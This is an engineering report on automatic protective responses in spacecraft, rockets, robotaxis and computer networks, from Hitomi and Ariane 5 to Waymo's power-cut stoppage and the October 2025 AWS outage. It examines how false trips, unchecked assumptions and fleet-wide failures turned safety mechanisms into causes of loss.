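The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016. Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft* put its cost at ¥31 billion. Hitomi worked out its orientation from two instruments. A gyroscope unit measured rotation many times a second, but with a small, slowly changing error. A star tracker was slower but did not drift. The software compared the two to estimate the gyroscope's error, then subtracted that error from the gyroscope's measurements.

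JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes a setting that made this estimate jump around for a few minutes after every turn to a new target. The designers accepted the jumps because the setting let the telescopes start observing sooner, and until 26 March the star tracker had always brought the estimate back to normal. At about 4:10 that morning, Japanese time, the tracker locked on to the stars and then lost them while the estimate was high, and the estimate froze at 21.7 degrees an hour. Hitomi was steady, but its software calculated that it was turning at that rate. The software tried to cancel this rotation with the reaction wheels, which made Hitomi start turning the other way. (Reaction wheels are heavy flywheels. When one speeds up, the craft turns in the opposite direction.)

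The rotation was so slow that a full turn would have taken almost 17 hours, and the star tracker was working again by 4:14. But the designers had set the software to ignore the tracker whenever it differed from the software's estimate by more than 1 degree, so that stray noise would not disturb an observation. At 21.7 degrees an hour, an error of 1 degree builds up in 2.8 minutes, and the outage seems to have lasted just long enough for that to happen. From then on the software rejected every correct reading, and the error grew.

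The designers had considered other safeguards that could have caught this, but left them out. Their stated policy was to avoid unnecessary switches to safe hold, as Hitomi's safe mode was called, because each one would interrupt observations. One safeguard would have switched to safe hold automatically after the software had rejected star-tracker data for a long time, but JAXA and the design company decided that ground staff could watch for that instead. Another would have used the Sun sensor, but it measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while normal observing needed up to 30, so the designers feared it would trigger safe hold unnecessarily. They instead had the software check a Sun angle calculated from the same faulty estimate, so the check did not detect the error.

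Handing the job to people was reasonable as long as they did it, though JAXA found that nobody had properly passed on the instructions. At 5:49, 7:31 and 9:52 that morning, ground stations in Spain and Australia received data from Hitomi that showed low power and odd temperatures. But the team had been using those passes to measure the craft's distance and wasn't monitoring its condition.

An automatic trip would have had hours to act. The designers had discussed one that would act when the Sun was more than 41 degrees from its proper direction. If the panels faced the Sun squarely at the start, a craft turning at 21.7 degrees an hour would reach 41 degrees in 1.9 hours, soon after six o'clock. Hitomi would probably have survived with the better design JAXA gives as an example, which goes into a safe hold that uses only the reaction wheels, switches to the backup computer and resets the bad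 estimate.

The spacecraft did have a limit on how much rotation its wheels could absorb. Magnetic coils normally unload the wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they need a correct orientation to push in the right direction. At the last contact the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of a permitted 120. JAXA estimates that they passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10, and that the software then stopped using the wheels and began a safe hold with thrusters. The software was responding to a real problem, but six hours late.

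The thrusters then fired the wrong way. Hitomi had extended a long boom after launch, which changed how its mass was distributed, so a support company calculated new thruster settings. One software tool produced a table with six negative numbers, which had to be entered into the next tool without their minus signs. The operator was doing this job for the first time, had no manual, and copied the signs across. A colleague was supposed to test the new settings in a simulator but did not understand that the request covered them. JAXA sent the settings to the satellite on 28 February without checking that anyone had tested them.

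JAXA gives a simplified example of what the minus signs did. The software fires thrusters 1 and 3 to turn the craft one way, and thrusters 2 and 4 to turn it the other way. Suppose it needs to fire thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 units of time. Its last step is to subtract the smallest of the four firing times from all four, which saves fuel when every thruster would otherwise fire at once.

| Firing time | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
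|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| With the minus signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| With the minus signs, after the fuel-saving step | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Subtracting −100 adds 100 to everything, so the wrong pair of thrusters fires. The software fired them to slow a rotation but made it faster, which triggered more firing. JAXA's structural analysis found that the boom would fail at between 90 and 125 degrees a second, depending on the direction of spin, and the solar panels at about 150. Hitomi had been turning at 0.006 degrees a second. It broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after the safe hold began.

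### What the three have in common

| | Mars Global Surveyor | Lewis | Hitomi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Array drive stopped moving, then a hot battery | Thrusters fired too much | Wheels passed their momentum limit |
| Was the guarded fault present? | No, both times | Yes | Yes, and earlier triggers had missed it |
| Response | New orientation, then an end to charging | Thrusters shut off on both computers | Safe hold using thrusters |
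| Fault that led to the trigger | Data sent to the wrong address | Uneven thrusters and an unmeasured axis | Frozen estimate of the gyroscope's error |
| Fault inside the response | No check for heat, a wrong rule about hot batteries, a corrupted antenna direction | No other means of holding an unstable axis | Minus signs in the thruster settings |
| Why nobody stepped in | Antenna pointed away from Earth | Crew off duty | Nobody was monitoring the data |

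Of the three spacecraft, only Mars Global Surveyor was lost because protective responses triggered falsely. Better triggers would not have saved Lewis, and Hitomi needed a trigger that acted sooner. Making protective responses rarer would have helped only Mars Global Surveyor and could have made things worse for Hitomi.

No check had covered the conditions in which the protective responses on Hitomi, Mars Global Surveyor and Lewis had to work. This description is more accurate than one explanation offered for all three, that the response relied on data or assumptions nobody had checked for the craft's current state. That explanation fits Hitomi exactly, since the boom had changed the craft and nobody had simulated the new settings. It also fits the antenna direction on Mars Global Surveyor, where the board found that periodic reviews should have made sure that settings suited the spacecraft's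 current state. It fits the same craft's rule about hot batteries less well, because that rule would have been wrong for a battery in sunlight at any time since launch. It doesn't fit Lewis as worded, because people had checked the safe mode at some length, but under conditions milder than the real ones.

As stated, the explanation could fit any failure. Whenever a protective response fails, some assumption behind it was wrong, and an investigator can always say afterwards that a good enough check would have found the error. The explanation needs to be tested on a new case and on responses that did not end in a loss.

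NASA lost its Lunar Trailblazer probe in February 2025, a day after launch. NPR (2026), which obtained the investigation through a Freedom of Information request, put the mission's cost at $72 million. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces the loss to a combination of faults in the craft's protective responses. The over-voltage threshold was too low, so the craft responded four times to an excessive voltage that didn't exist. A power specialist had corrected the threshold before launch, but the correction never reached the software. A sign error made the safe mode point the solar arrays away from the Sun, and the team had never tested the arrays from end to end with the final flight software. A bug also let the over-voltage response and the safe mode send conflicting commands to the arrays. The board concluded that the craft could have recovered from any one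 of these problems, given enough time, but not from all of them together.

*The Recovery of TOMS-EP*, by Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues, describes how the TOMS-EP satellite entered safe mode in December 1998, probably after radiation upset its computer. The software used thrusters to keep the panels pointed at the Sun and waited ten minutes for the reaction wheels to run down before switching to a mode that used little fuel. But use had smoothed the wheel bearings and cut their drag by more than 60%, so the wheels were still turning after ten minutes. The satellite wobbled as it began its planned spin, and a flaw in the software's logic kept it in thruster mode. It burned all 25 pounds of its remaining fuel in about six hours and was left spinning at 18 degrees a second.

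TOMS-EP had successfully entered the same safe mode six times before, despite the same software flaw. Nobody had checked whether the response would work with worn bearings, but this oversight caused no harm until the bearings wore. The craft still survived because it was spinning about its axis of largest moment of inertia with its panels towards the Sun, and the panels could produce enough power in most orientations. Engineers used its magnetic coils to slow the spin, and the craft was operating again by the start of 1999.

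The two satellites are unusually comparable. The Lewis board believed that TOMS measured rotation about all three axes, but Robertson and colleagues say that TOMS-EP's backup safe mode used the same kind of two-axis gyroscope as Lewis and did not measure roll, which they attribute to the budget. If they are right, TOMS-EP had the same gap in its measurements and survived largely because of its stable axis. They also note that controllers could have saved TOMS-EP's fuel by disabling the thrusters, but on Lewis the cut-off disabled the thrusters and led to the final loss of the craft.

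An unchecked assumption therefore makes a harmful response possible, but whether it destroys the machine depends on how much damage the response can do and whether people find out in time. Robertson and colleagues observe that several spacecraft have been lost, or nearly lost, when their thrusters misfired under automatic control, and they recommend safe modes that use wheels where possible. A wheel can give a craft only as much spin as it can store, while a thruster can keep adding spin until the fuel runs out. On all three lost craft, people did not find out about the problem in time.

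### How much three losses can show

These cases can't establish how often a protective response destroys a spacecraft, because agencies set up investigation boards after losses, while a safe mode that works gets at most a line in a mission log. The six successes on TOMS-EP are recorded in such detail only because the seventh attempt failed. Three losses in thirty uses of a protective response would be alarming, but three in several thousand, with hundreds of spacecraft saved, would be a very good record. A later section discusses how often spacecraft enter safe mode, which provides part of the missing total number of uses.

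A short run of successes is also weak evidence about the risk to a single craft. If each entry into safe mode had carried a 40% chance of failure, TOMS-EP would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through six in a row. Its risk was not constant, because the bearings kept wearing.

These losses don't show that the spacecraft would have been better off with no protection. Hitomi was already short of power and turned well away from the Sun when its safe hold began, so it might still have been lost without the safe hold, only more slowly. The reconstructions are also partly inference. JAXA had no data from Hitomi's last half-hour and relied on simulation, and NASA called the wrong upload the likely cause of the loss at Mars.

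### What the boards recommended

The Lewis board's five recommendations were all about management: realistic budgets and schedules, clear roles, formal handling of risk, independent technical reviews and better communication. The board thought outside engineers would probably have found the flaws if they had reviewed the testing. It also found that the designers of a commercial satellite with a very similar control system had analysed uneven thrusters and added more gyroscopes to the safe mode.

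After losing Mars Global Surveyor, NASA called for closer review of every non-routine change to stored data before upload, and for a check of whether contingency modes could overheat a spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (September 2007), a lessons-learned entry with the same title as the board's report, cites ten key recommendations on operating procedures, design weaknesses, and the risks of cutting costs late in a long mission.

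JAXA advised that no satellite should keep rejecting data from its star tracker for long, and that engineers should test new settings in a simulator before sending them to a satellite, unless they had verified the settings before launch. It also made independent verification compulsory and separated the roles of project manager and science lead, because one person had held both on Hitomi and the requirements had favoured observing time over safety.

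JAXA's other technical recommendation is that when star-tracker data are unusable, a satellite should determine its orientation from a direct measurement, such as the Sun sensor's reading or the power from its solar panels, and enter safe hold on that basis. Hitomi's designers had made the opposite choice. The change will probably cause some needless interruptions, and it makes a reliable safe hold more important because the satellite will use it more often. JAXA was already developing software for SLATS, one of its next satellites, to find the Sun from solar-panel output, a measurement that a wrong estimate of rotation cannot corrupt.

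## When is stopping or shutting down the wrong response?

The Lewis spacecraft's computers shut off its thrusters when only the thrusters were holding it steady. Stopping protects a machine only if it can stop safely where it is. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it has a state in which it can safely do nothing, like a lift that halts between floors with its brakes on. A fail-operational system has to keep working through a fault, as an airliner does until it lands. Fail-operational systems cost more to build because they need spare equipment that can take over at once and software that can work with incomplete measurements.

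Many machines need to stop in some situations and keep going in others. A delivery robot can safely stop on a wide pavement, but not halfway over a railway crossing. If a motor starts to overheat on the crossing, the robot should drive on and stop on the far side. A rule that immediately shuts down any hot motor would be right almost all the time, but it could destroy the robot on the crossing.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

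A rocket cannot stop safely in mid-flight. The European launcher Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to two computers that had shut themselves down, as their specification required.

Each computer belonged to an inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a rocket's orientation and motion. The main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running on standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer was supposed to switch to the other.

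The software in each unit calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. It then converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the result soon exceeded that range. The processor then raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction.

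This calculation was part of a function that aligns the unit on the launch pad and has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the function ran until about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and kept the function only so that the two rockets could share software.

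The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an exception, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The belief was correct for horizontal bias on Ariane 4's trajectory. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory.

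The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required the unit to report a failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor after any exception. Restarting in flight wasn't feasible because the unit could not easily work out its orientation again. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after ignition began, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer processed it as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The air tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket, as designed.

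Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware fault, such as a failed chip. The unit's output is no longer trustworthy, and the other unit is almost certainly fine. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault during a flight. If the faults are independent, both units fail on

(1/1,000)² = 1 flight in 1,000,000.

A backup doesn't help, however, against a software fault that depends on the flight path. Both units run the same program on nearly the same measurements, so if one fails, the other does too. If 1 flight in 1,000 sets off such a fault, the rocket still loses both units on 1 flight in 1,000. This is the common-cause failure defined earlier.

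The supplier followed the shutdown rule exactly, so the fault was in the specification. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Both shutdowns were also false trips, because the rule was meant to remove broken hardware and the hardware was working. The board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

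The inquiry report on Ariane 5 flight 501 also recommended that exceptions should, where feasible, affect only the task in which they occur. On flight 501, that would have ended the alignment function and left the rest of the unit running. The report also recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data. This can be dangerous too, because the data may be wrong. Hitomi turned away from the Sun because its software kept using a bad estimate. A degraded measurement therefore needs a label that the receiving computer can recognise. Ariane 5's main computer could not distinguish a diagnostic pattern from a measurement.

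### Critical events

A spacecraft can usually stop its work safely, but not always. According to NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to JPL's practice on Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini, a protective response during ordinary cruise should put the craft into a safe state that it can maintain for about two weeks while able to receive commands. During a critical event, the response should instead ensure that the craft completes the event on time, and the craft's own safety has lower priority until then.

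NASA's example is orbit insertion, when a spacecraft fires its engine to slow down enough for a planet's gravity to capture it. If the burn ends too soon, the craft flies past the planet. Suppose the burn has to last 30 minutes, the craft can tolerate a three-minute interruption, and a radio signal takes 40 minutes to reach Earth. Restarting the computer and resuming the burn within a minute would save the mission. If the craft went into safe mode and waited for instructions, they would arrive too late.

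A false trip is also more dangerous during a critical event. NASA normally requires that a protective response cause no hazard if it happens without a fault. During a critical event this is a goal, not a requirement, presumably because almost any interruption could be harmful. Designers can disable some responses during the event, but a real fault would then go unanswered. If one bad sensor could trigger a response that cancels a critical sequence, NASA calls for two independent detections at the same time. This makes false trips rarer but missed faults more likely, a trade-off calculated in a later section.

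The guide shares some of the Ariane programme's assumptions. To keep development simple, it usually doesn't require protective responses to cover design errors, and it assumes that a single hardware failure cannot spread to the backup. Under its priorities for critical events, Ariane's engineers would have had to keep the guidance running, but they could have followed its rules on redundancy and still missed the software fault.

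An event can be valuable without being critical, as was the case with the 71st close pass of Jupiter by NASA's Juno probe. Juno entered safe mode twice during the pass on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach and 45 minutes after it, according to the trade outlet SatNews. Safe mode worked as designed both times. Early indications were that both entries happened as Juno flew through Jupiter's radiation belts.

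Juno's instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, so the mission lost its observations from the closest part of the pass. The probe recovered fully, and its next close pass was due on 7 May, 33 days later. Safe mode was a reasonable response because keeping the probe mattered much more than one flyby out of more than 70. The same interruption during Juno's arrival in 2016 could have ended the whole mission.

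### Stopping the burn instead of the satellite

Designers can also add a milder response that takes effect before safe mode. The European Space Agency did this on Sentinel-1B, a radar satellite whose instrument had lost power in 2021. *Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes how its operators lowered the satellite's orbit so that it would re-enter the atmosphere within 25 years.

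The satellite's burns used four small thrusters that fired together. The thrusters lost strength unevenly, so each burn also twisted the satellite, and its reaction wheels had to absorb the rotation. In July 2023 a wheel exceeded its speed limit and the satellite went into safe mode. It was stable there but could not manoeuvre, even to avoid a collision. Recovery typically took a full working day and needed at least four people.

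The operators' new response shut off the thrusters and blocked any burns still in the satellite's command queue, but left everything else running. Its limits were tighter than those for safe mode, which remained as a backup.

| Measurement | Limit for stopping the burn | Limit for safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 250 radians per second | 385 radians per second |
| Error in orientation | 0.01 radians (0.6°) | 0.1 radians (5.7°) |
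| Error in rotation rate | 0.001 radians per second | 0.01 radians per second |

The first version monitored wheel speed but not orientation. In a simulation of the July burn, it successfully stopped the thrusters after 389 seconds. But when the operators simulated a complete failure of one thruster, the orientation error triggered safe mode before any wheel reached its new limit. They added limits on orientation and rotation, and tested them at a half, a fifth and a tenth of the safe-mode values. Only a tenth was low enough. With those limits, the response stopped the burn within 30 seconds whichever of the four thrusters failed, and no simulation ended in safe mode. The limits still allowed about three times the orientation error of a normal burn. The operators did not simulate two failures at once.

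Operators uploaded the response in September 2023, and it stopped four burns between 12 October and 12 December. The satellite did not enter safe mode again because of wheel speed or orientation errors. After each stop, one engineer could do the cleanup during a single radio pass.

Sintes Arroyo and colleagues count all four stops as having prevented a safe mode, but four is the maximum. Each stop came when the orientation error was only a tenth of the safe-mode limit, and some of those errors might not have grown much further. The thrusters were still getting worse, however, so at least some of these burns would probably have ended in safe mode.

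The milder response also had a drawback. Four burns of about 380 seconds each were planned. On 12 October the response stopped the second after 236 seconds and blocked the last two, so the satellite completed only about 40% of the planned burn time. The operators could make up the lost time because a satellite on its way down can wait a few days for its next burn. The same response would be wrong for a craft entering orbit around a planet, which can't wait. Sentinel-1B's operators could also turn the milder response off before a burn that had to continue, such as one to avoid a collision. ESA has since used a very similar response on Sentinel-1C, launched in December 2024.

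### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

A driverless car that can't continue its trip safely performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It stops in a way that should keep the crash risk as low as possible, for example by pulling over and parking. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition.

Pulling over resembles a protective response such as a spacecraft's safe mode, and it has its own triggers and false trips. But safe mode preserves a spacecraft with nobody aboard, while pulling over is designed mainly to protect the car's passengers and everyone else on the road. It may also prevent damage to the car, but an undamaged car is poor evidence that the manoeuvre worked, because the car may have stopped in front of an ambulance.

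Where a car stops matters as much as whether it stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably lose its level 4 classification, which is for cars that can handle their own failures without a human driver taking over.

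But moving out of the lane can be worse than staying in it. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts. If a person may be under the car, it should stay still until somebody has checked, even if it blocks traffic. But always stopping on the spot would be dangerous at a busy junction, so the car has to identify what it has hit, and where that person or object is now, before it can choose whether to stop or pull over.

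### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car might also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

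Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The cars managed well for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

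Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how many cars were stuck at dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote in its summary of a public hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. This seems to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo spokesperson explained that some cars stopped more than once.

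The stopped cars obstructed emergency services, according to city records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, but it acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

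Asking for help is a sensible rule for one car at one broken signal. Like the shutdown rule on Ariane 5, it works if the problems are independent, because help is then available. The power cut affected hundreds of cars at once. Suppose the remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 24 arrive. After half an hour, 120 requests are unanswered, and a car that joins the queue waits six minutes. A waiting car may also block other vehicles, including robotaxis that then need help themselves. The Voice of San Francisco puts the number of Waymo's remote assistants at about 70, but the company declined to tell the hearing how that compared with the size of its fleet.

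Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars seem to have worked as Waymo designed them to. In this report's terms, the rule was still a specification fault, because it allowed a car to wait in a junction for an answer that might not come soon.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The loss of safety depends on how often an assistant would have told a car to wait. Waymo does not report this in its account of the outage. The change also applies only to power cuts. An earthquake could also block roads and disable the phone network, leaving cars unable to ask for help.

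### Stoppages in 2026

A similar failure happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that police found no injuries and suspected a system failure. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) adds that a minimal-risk self-check had probably stopped the cars. The police statement, as Reuters and Caixin Global describe it, doesn't confirm this. If this explanation is correct, one fault triggered the same response across a fleet, and each car stopped regardless of how many others were stopping.

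San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026, this time because cars could not get to a charger. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident register, describes cars stuck near the Presidio, a large park, after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars used up their batteries while idling in the jam. A rule that sends a car to charge at a fixed battery level can't prevent this if the road to the charger is blocked. The car would need to leave earlier when it expects heavy traffic, or stay out of the area.

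Waymo tracked the storm that flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and the flooding disabled another, far fewer than in the December power cut. However, rain is easier to forecast than a substation fire, and the two events differed in too many other ways to show how much the smaller fleet helped.

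## Why do restarts and automatic repairs sometimes keep a system down?

Ariane 5's guidance units could not usefully restart in flight, but most computers can, and many restart themselves when something goes wrong. A restart clears the working memory and reloads the programs from storage. This fixes a fault in the working memory, such as a hung program. But if the fault is in something the computer reads back from storage, it returns after the restart and can trigger another, putting the machine in a restart loop.

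### The Spirit rover

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th Martian day, its signal dropped out during a radio session. The controllers first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Two of the rover's engineers, Reeves and Neilson, give the full explanation in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

The Mars rover Spirit kept its data as files in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. Each time the computer started, it built an index of those files in its working memory. When the software deleted a file, it kept the file's entry in the index, so the size of the index depended on the largest number of files that each folder had ever held. A wrong setting let the index grow without limit, and on the 18th day the computer ran out of working memory. The software should then have rejected the new file, but a second wrong setting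 made it suspend the program that had requested the memory.

A health monitor, which did much the same job as a watchdog, restarted the computer when it found a suspended program. The restart emptied the working memory, but the computer then rebuilt the index from flash and filled the memory again. As soon as the software tried to create another file, the same program stalled and the monitor restarted the computer again. Spirit also switched between two copies of its flight software at each restart. That would have helped if one copy had been damaged, but both read the same flash memory.

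The monitor correctly detected that a program had stopped, but restarting was the wrong remedy for a fault stored in flash memory. The restart rule also set no limit on how often the computer could repeat the same start-up.

The stalled program also kept a lock on the file system. Spirit's shutdown routine waited for that lock, with no time limit, before turning off the electronics for the night, so the rover stayed on through its 19th and 20th nights and ran down its batteries. When the charge got low, a protective response tried to shut the rover down and failed for the same reason. Before dawn on the 21st day, a separate circuit that guards against complete battery drain disconnected the batteries, which finally turned the electronics off. The rover started up again when sunlight reached its panels.

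The designers had built in waits between repeated restarts, which gave people a chance to send Spirit commands. If the software needed another restart while it was still starting up, it waited 15 minutes the first time, 15 the second and an hour the third, then repeated the pattern. On the 20th day a radio session happened to fall within one of the hour-long waits, and the data showed that the computer had restarted many times. None of the data came from flash memory, so the team began to suspect that memory or the software that read it.

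The next morning, the controllers spent more than two and a half hours repeatedly sending a command that tells the software not to use flash. The rover's hardware handles this command without the software, setting a few bits that the software reads during start-up. Spirit then created an empty file system in its working memory and started normally. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reported that the rover had restarted more than 130 times before the controllers regained control.

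The bits reverted whenever the power went off, so the controllers had to resend the command each morning. On the 27th day they deleted files left over from the flight to Mars, and on the 32nd they erased and rebuilt the flash memory. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without the command, an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder project. They also found that data from a test before landing had shown the free memory shrinking, but analysing those data had been a low priority.

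New software in April 2004 made the rover automatically start without flash after several restarts. It also limited how long the shutdown routine would wait for the lock, and used a hardware timer to cut the power if the shutdown still failed. The team left out the most direct fix, which was to cap the memory for the index. Nobody had explored how the software would behave at such a limit, and testing it would have delayed the other repairs on a rover that the team didn't expect to last long.

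### The AT&T network in 1990

Spirit's loop stayed inside one computer. In AT&T's long-distance telephone network, one switch's successful recovery made other switches restart.

At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January 1990, a switch in New York developed a minor hardware problem and ran its repair routine. According to AT&T (1990), the routine stops new calls for four to six seconds, and the switch signalled neighbouring switches to send it none during that time. The repair worked, but the way the switch signalled its return to service caused the trouble.

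*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays an explanation that AT&T's Larry Seese gave to the magazine *Telephony*. Under the old software, a recovered switch sent a message that it was working, and its neighbours double-checked. In mid-December, AT&T loaded a faster version onto all 114 switches of this type. With the new version, a recovered switch started sending calls straight away, and the first call to each neighbour served as the signal that it was back.

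The neighbour then needed several seconds to update its records. If two calls from the recovered switch arrived less than a hundredth of a second apart during the update, a software error damaged some of the neighbour's data. The neighbour took the affected processor out of service to restart it, and a duplicate processor took over. But the duplicate had the same software error, so a second close pair of calls could disable it too, cutting the neighbour off from the network that carries call instructions. When the neighbour recovered, it began sending calls again, with the same effect on the switches around it.

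The failure lasted nine hours, until 11:30 p.m., on a day with fewer calls than a normal Monday. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later account of the collapse, traces the error to a misplaced "break" instruction in one line of code and reports that over 50 million calls were blocked. AT&T's report doesn't include either detail.

Engineers steadied the network by suspending the signalling traffic on its backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the processors. A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests why this worked so well. Suppose a recovered switch sends each of ten neighbours 5 calls a second at random times, and each processor is vulnerable for 4 seconds. The average number of close pairs in that time is about

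5² × 4 × 0.01 = 1,

which gives a 63% chance of at least one. The chance of disabling both processors is then about 40%, so each recovery disables four neighbours on average and the failure spreads. Halving the calls divides the average number of close pairs by four. The chance for one processor falls to 22%, and for both to about 5%. Each recovery now disables only half a neighbour on average, so the chain reaction dies out. The software error is still there, and AT&T removed it the next day by going back to the previous version.

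### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from large data centres. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region spread through several systems meant to keep others running. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed timeline in Pacific time.

The first of these systems maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts a name into the addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to apply the latest plan, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

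One Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it didn't check again. By the time it reached DynamoDB's regional address, a faster Enactor had already installed a much newer plan there, and the slow one overwrote it. The faster Enactor then ran its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. That included the slow Enactor's plan, which was now in use, so deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB in the region at 11:48 p.m. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand, which they finished doing at 2:25 a.m.

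AWS calls this a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The check was supposed to stop old plans from replacing new ones, and it failed to do so. The clean-up followed its rule, but by Amazon's description the rule itself was faulty, because it covered a plan's age but not whether the plan was in use.

The second system managed the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. A manager program holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire while it was unavailable. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 would not start new ones on a server without a lease.

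When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew the missing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The managers stopped making progress, which the company calls "congestive collapse". Each manager was following its design, since it makes sense to renew an expired lease and retry a failed attempt. But the design didn't allow for so many expired leases at once, and the engineers had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse.

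At 4:14 a.m. the engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected manager machines. This emptied the queues, and every server had a lease again by 5:28. Restarting worked here because the backlog was causing the trouble, whereas on Spirit the cause was in flash memory and survived restarts.

The third system was the health checks for the Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines. The checks remove a machine from service when it fails and return it when it passes. That morning, the lease problem had left another system with a backlog of network settings to distribute, so new virtual machines entered service before they had a working connection. Although the machines were sound, they repeatedly failed and then passed their checks. The checks were right that the machines could not be reached, but the failures were false trips because the checks were designed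 to treat an unreachable machine as a broken one.

All this switching overloaded the health-check system itself and delayed its results. The delays triggered a larger protective response, which withdrew capacity from whole zones of the region. Some applications no longer had enough machines to handle their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers turned off the automatic withdrawal, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m.

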